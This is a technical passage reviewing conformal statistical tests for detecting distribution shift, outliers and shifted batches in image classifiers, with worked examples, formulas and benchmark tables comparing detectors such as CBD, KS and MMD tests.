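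The two tests differ only in how finely the operator can set the false-alarm rate. In the running example, the coverage test has a critical count of 72 and a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. It raises an alarm when the 28th lowest batch score is below the 2,001st lowest reference score. If the operator keeps using the 28th lowest batch score but raises the reference rank, the rank can rise to roughly 2,060 before the false-alarm rate reaches 5%, which gives the test a little more power.

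Lee and colleagues compared their p-value with two standard tests on samples with the same centre but different spreads. In each of 500 runs, they drew 30 reference points from a normal distribution with variance 1 and 30 comparison points from one with variance 3. Their test, based on the 0.8-quantile of the comparison points, detected the difference much more often than the rank-sum test and somewhat more often than a permutation test using the same quantile. We should expect this because about 31% of the comparison distribution lies above the reference distribution's 0.8-quantile, compared with 20% of the reference distribution.

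Using the median instead gave low power, though still higher than the rank-sum test's. The two distributions have equal medians, so the few detections probably came from the comparison sample's median varying more from run to run. The operator therefore has to choose the rank before seeing the batch, with some idea of where the change will appear.

The main practical advantage of the formula above over permutation tests is speed. It needs no random rearrangements, while a permutation test needs at least 19 to produce a p-value as low as 0.05, and many more for a stricter level. Lee and colleagues also give a version that uses several quantiles at once.

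### Testing for more than a tolerated share of outliers

Sometimes a few odd photographs are normal, and the operator wants an alarm only if there are too many. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) treats each input in the batch as an outlier with unknown probability $\pi$ and tests whether $\pi$ is above a tolerated level $\pi_0$. The motivating example is a hospital that wants to buy X-rays from other hospitals and inspects a small sample from each before buying more.

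For the count $T$, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{m} B(k)\,\Pr(\text{at most } T \text{ of } k \text{ ordinary inputs have p-values above } \lambda).$$

Here $B(k)$ is the binomial probability that $k$ of the $m$ inputs are ordinary when each is an outlier with probability $\pi_0$. The formula assumes the worst case, in which outliers never have p-values above $\lambda$, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its nominal level. When $\pi_0 = 0$, only the term for $k = m$ remains, and the formula gives the Beta-Binomial p-value.

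In the running example, 71 passes out of 100 give a p-value of about 2% if the operator tolerates no outliers. If the operator tolerates 5%, the p-value rises to about 15%, because a batch with 5% outliers would average only about 76 passes in the worst case. The batch is therefore evidence that something has changed, but not that more than 5% of the photographs are outliers.

Vejling and colleagues give such p-values for four statistics. Those for the count and for a single order statistic are valid at any sample size. Those for Fisher's statistic and for the sum of the p-values rely on the large-sample correction of Bates and colleagues, so they are valid only as the reference sample grows. To get a cut-off for either of these two statistics that is also valid in small samples, the operator can draw the number of ordinary inputs from the binomial distribution, simulate their p-values, and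 give every outlier the smallest possible p-value. The cut-off is valid because no real outlier can have a smaller p-value than that.

The experiments used photographs of the retina, with ordinary images from one collection and outliers from another. The reference sample had only 40 images, and ten sources each supplied a batch of 40. The share of outliers in each source was random, between 0 and 100%. The table gives each test's detection rate among the sources whose share of outliers exceeded the tolerated level.

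| Statistic | Valid in small samples | None tolerated | 10% tolerated | 20% tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count above a cut-off | yes | 91% | 81% | 70% |
| One order statistic | yes | 81% | 79% | 75% |
| Fisher | no | 89% | 76% | 61% |
| Sum of p-values | no | 88% | 80% | 71% |

Fisher's test loses the most power as the tolerance rises, because a batch with a permitted share of outliers already contains some tiny p-values that the test has to discount. The order statistic, here the 27th smallest of the 40 p-values, loses the least because a moderate number of outliers does not affect it much.

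In separate runs, half the sources were exactly at the tolerated level, and the aim was to keep wrong detections to 10% of all detections. With no outliers tolerated, wrong detections made up 10.6% of detections for the count and 11.2% for the order statistic. The order statistic's excess of 1.2 points over 2,000 simulations is probably not due to chance. This excess doesn't contradict the theory, because the published guarantee covers the count with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and the experiment used an adaptive variant. For Fisher's test, the share was only 6.4%, and 1.5% when the tolerance was 20%, so the large-sample approximation was conservative here.

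For fewer than about 100 reference scores, Vejling and colleagues recommend the count when the batch is larger than the reference sample and the order statistic when it is smaller, because the count can take about $m$ different values and the order statistic about $n$. With more reference data, they favour Fisher's statistic for low tolerances and the sum for higher ones, since neither requires the operator to choose a cut-off or a rank.

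### A few extreme inputs or a small shift in all of them

The running example, with 10,000 reference scores and a batch of 100, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the batch shifts in one of two ways. In the first, either one or five photographs score below the entire reference sample while the rest are ordinary. In the second, every score drops slightly, by 0.3 standard deviations after we rescale the ordinary scores to a standard normal distribution. The following are approximate probabilities of an alarm at the 5% level.

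| Test | One extreme photograph | Five extreme photographs | Every score slightly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Fisher | 18% | over 99% | 86% |
| Average p-value (rank-sum) | 7% | 21% | 90% |
| Count at 80% coverage | 5% | 18% | 66% |

Simes' test is best for detecting one or two extreme inputs. The average p-value is best for detecting a small shift in all the inputs, because it uses every rank and gives no special weight to the lowest. Fisher's test is nearly as good at detecting that shift and also detects a handful of extreme inputs, so it is a sensible default when the operator doesn't know what to expect. Simes' test has the least power against a shift in all the inputs. The count has less than Fisher's test or the average p-value, partly because it uses only one threshold and partly because its actual false-alarm rate is only 3.5%.

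Running all four tests and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate. One simple solution is to run Simes' and Fisher's tests at 2.5% each. Together they still always detect a single extreme photograph, and Fisher's test alone still detects the small general shift about 78% of the time.

Magnani and colleagues have a more elaborate method that uses the data to choose the test, and even the model that computes the scores. The operator sets aside an additional sample of ordinary inputs. Each candidate test compares this sample with the pooled reference sample and batch, and the operator keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence. The chosen test then compares the batch with the reference sample. The choice doesn't depend on which of the pooled inputs are from the batch, so the scores remain exchangeable and the final p-value is valid. But pooling also dilutes the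 shift. With 100 new photographs among 10,100, the choice would be based on very weak evidence, and splitting the 5% between two tests is likely to work better.

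## Selecting inputs within a batch and comparing many batches

An alarm for a whole batch does not identify which photographs caused it. The operator could test each photograph's conformal p-value at the 5% level, but in an unshifted batch of 100 this would flag about five ordinary photographs. If a batch contained three real outliers, most of the flags would be wrong. Selection methods instead limit the share of flags that are wrong. They also help identify which of many batches, such as those from 50 hospitals, differ from the reference sample.

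### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Suppose a method selects $R$ inputs as outliers, and $V$ of them are really ordinary. The false discovery rate is the average proportion of wrong selections,

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right],$$

where the proportion counts as zero if the method selects nothing.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps this rate at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and selects the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. The following example applies the procedure to six photographs at a level of 10%.

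| Rank $k$ | p-value | Cut-off $0.10 \times k/6$ | At or below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.017 | yes |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.033 | no |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.050 | yes |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.067 | no |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.083 | no |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.100 | no |

The last "yes" is at rank 3, so the procedure selects the first three photographs, including the second, which did not meet its own cut-off. Separate tests at 10% would have selected four photographs, and the Bonferroni correction would have selected only one.

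The cut-offs come from an estimate of how many ordinary photographs would be selected by chance. Suppose we select every photograph whose p-value is at most $t$. If all six were ordinary, we would select about $6t$ of them. At $t = 0.041$ that is 0.25 photographs, or 8% of the three selected. At $t = 0.090$ it is 0.54, or 13.5% of the four selected, which is over the 10% limit. The procedure chooses the largest selection for which this estimated percentage is at most 10%.

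The guarantee applies to the average proportion of wrong selections over many batches. In this batch, the true proportion can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### Selecting outliers

When testing for outliers, the null hypothesis for each photograph is that it came from $P$. The p-values in a batch are dependent because they share a reference sample, so the original proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which assumes independence, does not apply. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure also controls the false discovery rate under positive regression dependence, which conformal p-values satisfy. Bates and colleagues conclude that the false discovery rate is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of ordinary inputs in the batch. If 90% of the photographs are ordinary, running the procedure at a nominal level of 10% keeps the false discovery rate at or below 9%.

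An operator can recover the difference by using Storey's method to estimate $\pi_0$ from the number of large p-values, then running the procedure at $\alpha/\hat\pi_0$. With positively dependent p-values in general, this adjustment can fail to control the false discovery rate, but Bates and colleagues prove that it does control the rate for conformal p-values.

They tried the adjusted version on public datasets at a nominal level of 20%, with outliers making up 10% of each test set.

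| Dataset | Average false discovery rate | Rate that one reference sample in ten exceeds | Share of outliers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 22.8% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 42% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 18% |
| Forest cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1% |

The average rate is close to its target or below it, but an operator with an unlucky reference sample can have a noticeably higher rate. Identifying individual outliers is also harder than detecting that a batch contains some. On the mammography data, the procedure found 18% of the outliers, while Fisher's test detected 60% of the contaminated batches, though half the inputs in those batches were outliers.

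A small reference sample also limits what the procedure can select, because no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. With 100 photographs, 100 reference scores and a level of 10%, the procedure selects either at least ten photographs or none.

### Selecting inputs by an unseen outcome

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) uses the same procedure to find inputs with desirable outcomes before those outcomes are measured. For example, a laboratory may want to select compounds whose activity $Y$ exceeds a target $c$. The null hypothesis for each compound is that $Y \le c$.

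The reference sample consists of compounds with known activity. Suppose a model predicts an activity of 9 for a new compound and the target is 5. The compound will miss the target only if its activity is at least 4 below the prediction. If 2 of 99 reference compounds had activities more than 4 below their predictions, the p-value is $(1+2)/100 = 0.03$. Jin and Candès prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of selected compounds that miss their targets at or below its level when the reference and new compounds are independent draws from the same distribution and the targets are fixed.

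These p-values are unusual because the theory bounds a joint probability. Whether a compound fails is random, and the probability that it fails *and* has a p-value of at most $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Small p-values can be more common among failing compounds alone. If half of all compounds fail, up to a fraction $2\alpha$ of the failures may have p-values of at most $\alpha$. The false discovery guarantee still holds.

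Ordinary prediction sets do not control the share of selections that are wrong. Jin and Candès used data on compounds tested against HIV, of which only 3% were active, and selected every compound whose 90% prediction set contained only "active". About 80% of the selections were wrong, and more than 35% were wrong even at 99% coverage. Among 1,000 compounds, 90% coverage permits 100 mistakes, and with the one-sided sets in this experiment, every mistake was an inactive compound labelled active. If all 100 mistakes occur, at least 77% of the selections are wrong, because only 30 compounds are active.

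*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) criticises the method for a different reason, arguing that its p-values are larger than necessary, which reduces its power. The paper proposes a method based on likelihood ratios instead.

An operator could use selection by outcome to find photographs that the classifier has probably labelled correctly. But this method cannot detect a shift, because its guarantee assumes there is none. An unshifted batch contains plenty of correctly labelled photographs, so selecting some of them is not evidence of a shift.

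### Selection as a test for shift

Selecting outliers gives a test for shift. If every photograph in the batch came from $P$, any selection is wrong, so the proportion of wrong selections is one if the procedure selects anything and zero otherwise. The false discovery rate is then the probability of selecting anything. An operator who controls the false discovery rate at 5% and treats any selection as an alarm therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

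This is equivalent to Simes' test, because both raise an alarm exactly when some $p_{(k)}$ is at most $\alpha k/m$. It therefore catches a single extreme photograph but usually misses the small shift in the earlier comparison, where every score dropped by 0.3 standard deviations.

The procedure is weak at detecting the small general shift because that shift only doubles or triples the number of p-values below a cut-off. At the 5% level, the procedure needs at least 20 times as many as an unshifted batch has on average.

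| Cut-off | p-values needed below it | Average number, no shift | Average number, every score slightly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 8.9 |

The same shift lowers the average p-value from 0.50 to about 0.42, a drop of 2.9 standard deviations for a batch of 100. The batch as a whole gives strong evidence of the shift, but no single photograph contributes enough to stand out.

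### Counting outliers without naming them

*Closed testing* gives a lower confidence bound on the number of outliers in a batch, even when it cannot identify them. This is more informative than a single alarm for the batch, but less specific than a list of suspected outliers.

Magnani and colleagues give an example using scores that Ludbrook and Dudley published in 1998, where high scores are suspicious. The seven reference scores run from 5.42 to 7.11, and the five batch scores are 6.51, 7.56, 7.61, 7.84 and 11.5. Four of the five are above every reference score, but with only seven reference scores, each of those four has a p-value of 1/8, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% selects none of them.

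Closed testing applies a batch test to every possible group of inputs. With a one-sided rank-sum test, the least suspicious group of each size gives the following p-values.

| Size of group | Least suspicious group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | all five | 12/792 = 0.015 |
| 4 | 6.51 and any three others | 12/330 = 0.036 |
| 3 | 6.51 and any two others | 11/120 = 0.092 |

At the 5% level, the test rejects every group of four or five inputs, so the largest group that could be all ordinary has three. We can therefore be 95% confident that at least two of the five inputs are outliers.

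Running this many tests requires no correction because the guarantee depends on only one of them, the test of the group that contains exactly the ordinary inputs. That test wrongly rejects the group at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't, the largest unrejected group is at least as big as the group of ordinary inputs, so subtracting the largest unrejected group's size from the batch size cannot overstate the number of outliers.

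The same tests give bounds for any part of the batch. All the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the operator may look at the data before deciding which part to examine. In this example, at least two of the four highest scores are outliers and at least one of the three highest is, but the bound for the two highest is zero. The calculation is manageable even for large batches. A batch of 100 has about $10^{30}$ groups, but to bound the total number of outliers with a rank-sum test, the operator only has to test the least suspicious group of each size.

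Magnani and colleagues tried the method on simulated particle collisions, where the outliers are rare events of interest to physicists. Each test set had 10,000 events, and there were 1,000 reference scores. The table compares Simes' test with a version that chooses the test from the data, using the extra sample described earlier. The bounds hold with 90% confidence.

| True number of outliers | Median bound, Simes | Median bound, test chosen from data | Runs with an alarm, Simes | Runs with an alarm, test chosen from data |
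|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 16% |
| 500 | 0 | 68 | 4% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 624 | 54% | 98% |
| 1,500 | 272 | 1,094 | 88% | 100% |

With 1,000 outliers, the chosen test typically established that at least 624 were present. On the scores used for Simes' test, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% would have selected nothing in nearly half the runs. With only 1,000 reference scores, it has to select at least 100 events or none. The extra sample also matters, because when Magnani and colleagues simply kept the most striking result, they got an alarm in 47% of the runs with no outliers.

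The bound can be far below the true number of outliers when a shift is small but affects every input. If every score in a batch of 100 photographs drops by 0.3 standard deviations, all 100 come from a changed distribution. By a rough calculation, the rank-sum version would typically give a bound of about eight outliers, which doesn't mean the other 92 are ordinary.

### Many batches and one reference sample

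Now suppose 50 hospitals each send a batch, and the operator wants a list of those whose data differ from the reference sample. The null hypothesis for each hospital is that its distribution equals $P$. The operator can compute one p-value for each batch and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 50 p-values. The false discovery rate here is the expected share of unshifted hospitals on the list.

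All 50 p-values depend on the same reference sample. Splitting that sample among the hospitals would make the p-values independent, but 100 reference points would leave only two per hospital. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting is unnecessary for batch conformal p-values, which compare one order statistic of each batch with the reference scores. These p-values have positive regression dependence across the unshifted batches, so the procedure at level $\alpha$ keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha K_0/K$, where $K_0$ of the $K$ batches are unshifted. The theorem requires that no scores tie and that the batches are independent of one another. Independence could fail if some patients attend two hospitals.

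This is again an average over reference samples. An unlucky sample can make many unshifted hospitals look unusual at once, so false discoveries tend to occur together.

To check the theorem, Lee and colleagues drew 100 reference points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and compared them with 20, 50 or 200 groups of 30 to 50 points each. Either half or 70% of the groups were unshifted, and the means of the others were higher by 1, 2 or 3. The false discovery rate stayed close to the theoretical limit throughout. With 50 groups, the method had about as much power as a test that assumed normal data and used the true standard deviation. When they replaced the normal distribution with one that produces occasional enormous values, the method had much more power than t-tests, because such values can greatly change a group's mean but barely affect its ranks.

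They also compared it with a simpler approach, which tests one random point from each group as a possible outlier. This also controls the false discovery rate but often has low power, as a rough calculation for 50 groups, 100 reference points and a 10% level shows. The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the procedure selects either no groups or at least five. Five groups are enough if their random points exceed all 100 reference points, and ten are enough if their points exceed at least 99. If 25 groups have shifted by a full standard deviation, on average only about two of their random points exceed all 100 reference points, and between three and four exceed at least 99. But the median of 40 points varies by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation is easy to detect from the median.

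Lee and colleagues applied the method to a hepatitis C trial with ten study sites, comparing patients' age, body mass index, sex and platelet count. The largest site had 284 patients. They used half of these patients to build a score for how far a patient is from the average, and the other half as the reference sample. The method found no site that differed at any commonly used significance level. Lee and colleagues regard this as partial support for pooling the sites, but the score is one-sided, so the method would miss a site whose patients had low scores because they were unusually close to the average.

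In the same trial, the method was used to look for patient groups in which treatment raised platelet counts more than in a reference group. At a 10% level, it selected 6 of 25 groups when comparing lower quartiles, 5 when comparing medians and 9 when comparing upper quartiles. Only two groups were selected in all three comparisons. An operator should choose the order statistic beforehand, because running all three and keeping the longest list would invalidate the guarantee.

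Fisher's test also gives one p-value per batch, but the theorem does not cover it. In experiments by Bates and colleagues with batches of ten, the average false discovery rate was between 7% and 9% at a nominal level of 10%. Operators who want a guarantee can use calibration-conditional p-values, which make the batches' results independent once the reference sample is fixed.

### When ordinary inputs have changed too

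Sometimes the operator knows that the batch differs from the reference sample and does not want an alarm for that difference. Suppose 40% of the reference photographs were taken at night, but today's schedule raises the share to 80%. The model is less confident on night photographs, so an unadjusted test would raise an alarm just because the schedule changed.

Weights can correct for this. Let $w(x)$ be the *density ratio*, which is how much more common an input like $x$ is among today's ordinary inputs than in $P$. Here it is $0.8/0.4 = 2$ for a night photograph and $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$ for a day one. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) replaces the count of reference inputs with a sum of such weights. For outliers with low scores, this gives

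$$p = \frac{w(x_{\text{new}}) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \le s_{\text{new}}} w(x_i)}{w(x_{\text{new}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

In an example with the five reference scores 0.62, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97, the two lowest are from night photographs. A new night photograph scores 0.70, so its ordinary p-value is $2/6 = 0.33$. With a weight of 2 for each night photograph and $\tfrac13$ for each of the others, the reference weights add up to $2 + 2 + 3 \times \tfrac13 = 5$. The weighted p-value is $(2+2)/(2+5) = 0.57$, which is higher because a low score is less surprising when most photographs are taken at night.

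The density ratio must be known, at least up to a constant factor. In this example, that means assuming that only the mix of day and night photographs has changed, not the distribution within each group. The reference sample must also come from a distribution that includes every kind of ordinary input. If the camera had never worked at night, the sample would contain no night photographs to reweight.

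Estimating the ratio by comparing the reference sample with today's batch would hide the changes the test is meant to detect. If a smudge on the lens made blurred photographs more common, the estimated weights would adjust for the blur as if it were part of the tolerated change, and the test could no longer detect the smudge. The weights should come from something the operator already accepts, such as the schedule.

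Large weights also make p-values coarse. If 1% of 10,000 reference photographs were taken at night and half of today's were, each night photograph has a weight of 50. The smallest p-value a night photograph from today can get is then about $50/10{,}050$, or 0.005, instead of 0.0001 without weights.

When outliers are selected with weighted p-values, each p-value depends on the new input's own weight, so the argument for positive dependence does not carry over automatically. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) uses *e-values* instead. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so under the null it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on each other, and the paper's weighted form extends this to a known shift.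 One application is picking out malicious prompts sent to a language model, with harmless prompts as the reference sample.

If the tolerated change affects only the mix of a few categories, the operator can avoid weights by comparing night photographs with night references and day photographs with day references. The p-values within each category are then ordinary conformal p-values. They are positively dependent within a category and independent between categories, so the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds. The operator does not need to know today's mix, but does need enough reference photographs in each category.

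## What the image-classifier experiments show

The main evidence for CBD is a 2023 benchmark in which Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared it with six other detectors on ImageNet photographs. CBD usually performed best of the seven on batches of 200 images or fewer. The benchmark can't show whether this advantage comes from the coverage bounds, because none of the other detectors applied a rank test to the confidence score that CBD uses.

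### How the benchmark works

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 49,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the reference sample and held out the other 1,000 for testing. They repeated this for 15 random splits, with seven batch sizes from 10 to 1,000 and three pretrained classifiers: ResNet50, the smaller MobileNetV3-S, and the small vision transformer ViT-T.

There were eight conditions, some in several strengths. The last column gives ResNet50's accuracy, which is 80.4% on unaltered images.

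| Condition | Versions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise, computed in one step | 4 | 59–77% |
| Adversarial noise, computed in ten steps | 1 | 75% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 4 | 46–79% |
| Rotation by 5 to 25 degrees | 4 | 68–77% |
| Zooming out | 3 | 66–79% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's categories) | 1 | not applicable |
| ImageNet-A (natural photographs that fool classifiers) | 1 | not reported |
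| No shift | 1 | 80.4% |

Adversarial noise consists of tiny pixel changes calculated to make the classifier fail. The faintest version costs ResNet50 less than four points of accuracy.

Two of the rival detectors run KS tests with a Bonferroni correction. One tests each of the 1,000 class probabilities, and the other each number in the *embedding*, the list of features the network computes just before its final layer. Two more apply MMD to the same outputs. The remaining two use t-tests to compare the batch with the reference sample, one on average confidence and the other on average entropy. The MMD detectors used only 1,000 reference images because MMD takes a lot of computation, so the benchmark may understate MMD's power.

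### Average results

The main measure is again AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a shifted batch above an unshifted one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. If a detector's scores are roughly normal and equally spread in both kinds of batch, a detector with an AUROC of 75% catches about a quarter of shifted batches at an actual false-alarm rate of 5%. At the same rate, a detector with an AUROC of 90% catches 57%, and one with 99% catches 95%.

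These are the average AUROCs for ResNet50, in per cent.

| Batch size | CBD | KS, class probabilities | MMD, embeddings | t-test, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 61 | 75 | 64 |
| 20 | 88 | 73 | 79 | 73 |
| 50 | 95 | 87 | 87 | 74 |
| 100 | 93 | 89 | 83 | 80 |
| 200 | 97 | 94 | 83 | 84 |
| 500 | 98 | 99 | 83 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 90 |

With ten images, CBD scores 17 points higher than the KS test on class probabilities but only three points higher than the kernel test. By 500 images, the KS test does as well as CBD. Results are similar for the other networks. With ViT-T and ten images, CBD reaches 89% and the next-best method 69%. With MobileNetV3-S and 20 images, CBD reaches 80% and the KS test on class probabilities 84%.

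CBD's result for ten images looks worse when one kind of error (false alarms or missed shifts) is held at 5% and the other is measured. With ResNet50, the other error rate is 84% for CBD, 67% for the KS test on class probabilities and 56% for the KS test on embeddings. With 50 images, CBD has the lowest rate of the three, at 17%. So CBD's advantage with ten images is of little use to an operator who needs a strict limit on one kind of error.

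### Where CBD wins and loses

The averages hide large differences between shifts. The following AUROCs are for ResNet50.

| Shift | Batch size | CBD | KS, class probabilities | MMD, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint adversarial noise | 10 | 71 | 32 | 61 |
| Faint adversarial noise | 200 | 99 | 80 | 63 |
| Slight zoom-out | 10 | 70 | 42 | 57 |
| Slight zoom-out | 200 | 76 | 91 | 28 |
| ImageNet-O | 10 | 61 | 62 | 96 |
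| ImageNet-O | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CBD does best on the adversarial noise, which in this version lowers accuracy by about five points. On ImageNet-O with ten images, it does much worse than the kernel test on embeddings, probably because an embedding describes what is in the picture, so an unfamiliar object can change it a lot while the classifier's confidence stays within its usual range. CBD needs 50 images to reach 99% on this shift. ImageNet-A doesn't help distinguish the detectors, because they all score at least 98% with ten images.

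ImageNet-O also shows why an average can be a poor summary of the scores. The t-test on entropy stays between 39% and 64% for every batch size up to 500. CBD uses one minus the entropy, which carries the same information, and reaches 84% with 20 images. The average entropy evidently changes little, but the uneven coverage shortfalls described earlier indicate that the distribution of the scores does change. Any test that compares whole distributions could detect this change, even without coverage bounds.

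### How precise the figures are

CBD's AUROC on the slight zoom-out is 81% with 50 images, 72% with 100 and 76% with 200. More images should make a shift easier to detect, so these differences are probably noise.

A held-out set of 1,000 images contains only one batch of 1,000, so at that size the AUROC for one shift compares 15 shifted batches with 15 unshifted ones. An AUROC near 75% then has a standard error of about nine points. On the slight zoom-out, CBD scored 15 points below the KS test. If the smaller sizes also used one batch per split, that gap would be about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two detectors' errors are independent.

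The averages are steadier because they combine 18 shifted versions. But 16 of those versions alter the same held-out images, so their errors don't cancel completely. Even the average for CBD falls by two points between 50 and 100 images, and the average for the KS test on embeddings falls by six. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. CBD's 20-point lead with ViT-T and ten images is much harder to attribute to chance.

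Some of the rival methods' results are strange. On the slight zoom-out with 1,000 images, for example, MMD on embeddings has an AUROC of 18%, so it usually gives the *unshifted* batch the higher shift score. That is about three standard errors below guessing, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't explain it. MMD's average may therefore understate how well a kernel test can do.

The 15 splits also provide little evidence about how the method performs when the reference sample is unrepresentative by chance. Any two of the reference samples share about 98% of their images, so the thresholds hardly vary between splits. The results mostly reflect variation between batches.

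### Thresholds, tolerance and score

Bar-Shalom and colleagues varied CBD's settings on ResNet50, trying values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.0001. Ten thresholds with $\delta = 0.01$ did best. The entropy score did slightly better than plain confidence, and performance varied with the number of thresholds and $\delta$ in a similar way for both scores.

The main benchmark uses the best settings. If Bar-Shalom and colleagues chose them after seeing these results, the published averages favor CBD, because the other methods weren't tuned this way. The effect is probably small, since most settings with ten or more thresholds performed similarly.

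The recommended settings for a robust detector are many thresholds and a small $\delta$. However, extra thresholds raise the t-test's false-alarm rate, an increase that AUROC doesn't show. These settings are therefore safe only if the cut-off is set by simulation.

### Run time

With a simulated reference sample of one million and a batch of ten, CBD took 0.0005 seconds and the KS test on class probabilities took 97 seconds. CBD stores only ten threshold-bound pairs. For each new image, it computes one score and compares it with the ten thresholds, so the size of the reference sample does not affect detection time.

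The KS test checks 1,000 class probabilities, each with a million reference values. The benchmark's version reprocesses all billion numbers for every batch. If sorting accounts for most of the time, the same test would take about four seconds with the 49,000 images used in the real experiments.

An operator could avoid much of this work by sorting the reference values once and storing them. Finding a new value's rank among a million sorted ones takes about 20 comparisons, so a batch of ten would need about 200,000 comparisons in total. Storing a billion numbers would still be a burden, but a KS test on a single confidence score would need only a million. The t-tests also take little computation. In their preprint, Bar-Shalom and colleagues wrote that this computation grows with the reference sample, but in the conference version they note that storing the reference mean and standard deviation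 removes this dependence. The enormous speed advantage is therefore over only one rival method, run in a particular way.

Running time also depends on the software. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) timed detectors intended for drones and found that the KS test ran faster in the Alibi-Detect library than in NannyML. They also note that the operator has to wait for a full batch before testing it. If a camera sends one photograph a minute, a batch of ten takes ten minutes to arrive, so even a 97-second test may be acceptable, but that would be too slow for a service that checks thousands of batches an hour.

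### The comparison that is missing

CBD uses one score instead of the 1,000 used by the KS test on class probabilities, and it averages coverage shortfalls instead of taking the largest gap between two curves. The benchmark doesn't test these differences separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

Using a single score could account for much of the advantage in small batches. Among 1,000 class probabilities, a few will show large gaps by chance in any batch of ten. The Bonferroni correction therefore requires a p-value below $0.05/1000 = 0.00005$. With ten images and a large reference sample, the gap between the curves then has to reach about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 for a single test at 5%. Few mild shifts produce a gap of 0.7 in any one output.

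The t-test on entropy uses a single score, but it compares only averages. A fair comparison would run the rank-sum and KS tests on CBD's own score, using the same batches. When a shift lowers confidence at every threshold, $V$ is nearly the same as the rank-sum statistic, so the two should perform about equally well.

The closest available evidence is from 2024. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues) ran KS tests on single scores with ResNet50 and a reference sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. With batches of only three images, the test on plain confidence had an AUROC of 89% for photographs of unfamiliar objects and 84% for drawings, paintings and other renderings of familiar ones. These results show that a simple test on one score can work with very few images. They don't show that a KS test would beat CBD, because the shifts were much more severe than most in the CBD benchmark.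 ResNet50 classified only about 1% of the renderings correctly.

On the unfamiliar objects, the same KS test had an AUROC of 67% with the worst of 14 scores and 95.5% with the best. Combining all 14 with Fisher's method gave 95.7%, hardly better than the best single score, but it removes the need for an operator to know in advance which score is best.

The benchmark also leaves out the false-alarm rate at a fixed significance level, which AUROC doesn't measure. The no-shift condition could have provided this rate, but 15 splits would give only a rough estimate. If 3 of 15 unshifted batches caused an alarm, the exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 48%. Several thousand unshifted batches would give a precise estimate, and they are easy to simulate.

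### Later comparisons

Independent tests of CBD are scarce. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (2024) describes the method in its literature review and credits it with better detection accuracy than earlier methods. The later comparisons below do not include CBD, but they show how other detectors perform on small batches and how much the results depend on the data.

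In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) compared eight detectors at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Their own method, D3M, samples many plausible versions of the classifier's last layer and measures how often their predictions differ from the classifier's. Detectron, an earlier method, fine-tunes new models to disagree with the classifier on the batch while agreeing with it on the training data. The table shows the share of shifted batches that each of five detectors caught. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals.

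| Detector | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% |
| Ensemble of networks | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |

On CIFAR-10.1, neither black-box shift detection nor the relative Mahalanobis score, which measures how unusual an image's features are, did better than raising alarms at random 10% of the time. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), the paper that introduced Detectron, ran a KS test directly on the Mahalanobis score. Reducing each image to one number therefore does not guarantee power, because the test can detect a shift only if it changes the distribution of that number.

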